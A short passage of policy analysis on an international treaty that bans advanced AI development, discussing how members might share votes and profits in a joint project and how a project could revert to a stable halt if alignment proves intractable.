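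The table assumes that members agree on the change. In case they don't, the treaty should keep the ban in force until a project is approved and ready to start. Members might find it easier to agree on how to divide votes and profits when they sign the ban, before they know who would be ahead ten years later. They would still need a way to revise those shares, or a country that had grown much stronger might prefer to leave.

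A project could also turn back into a ban. One contributor to Plan A suggests that if alignment proved intractable, evidence from more capable AI might help governments agree on a more stable halt. They would have much better reasons to stop than they have today, but they would also have more chips to account for, more people who knew how to build dangerous systems, and economies that depended on the companies they were stopping.
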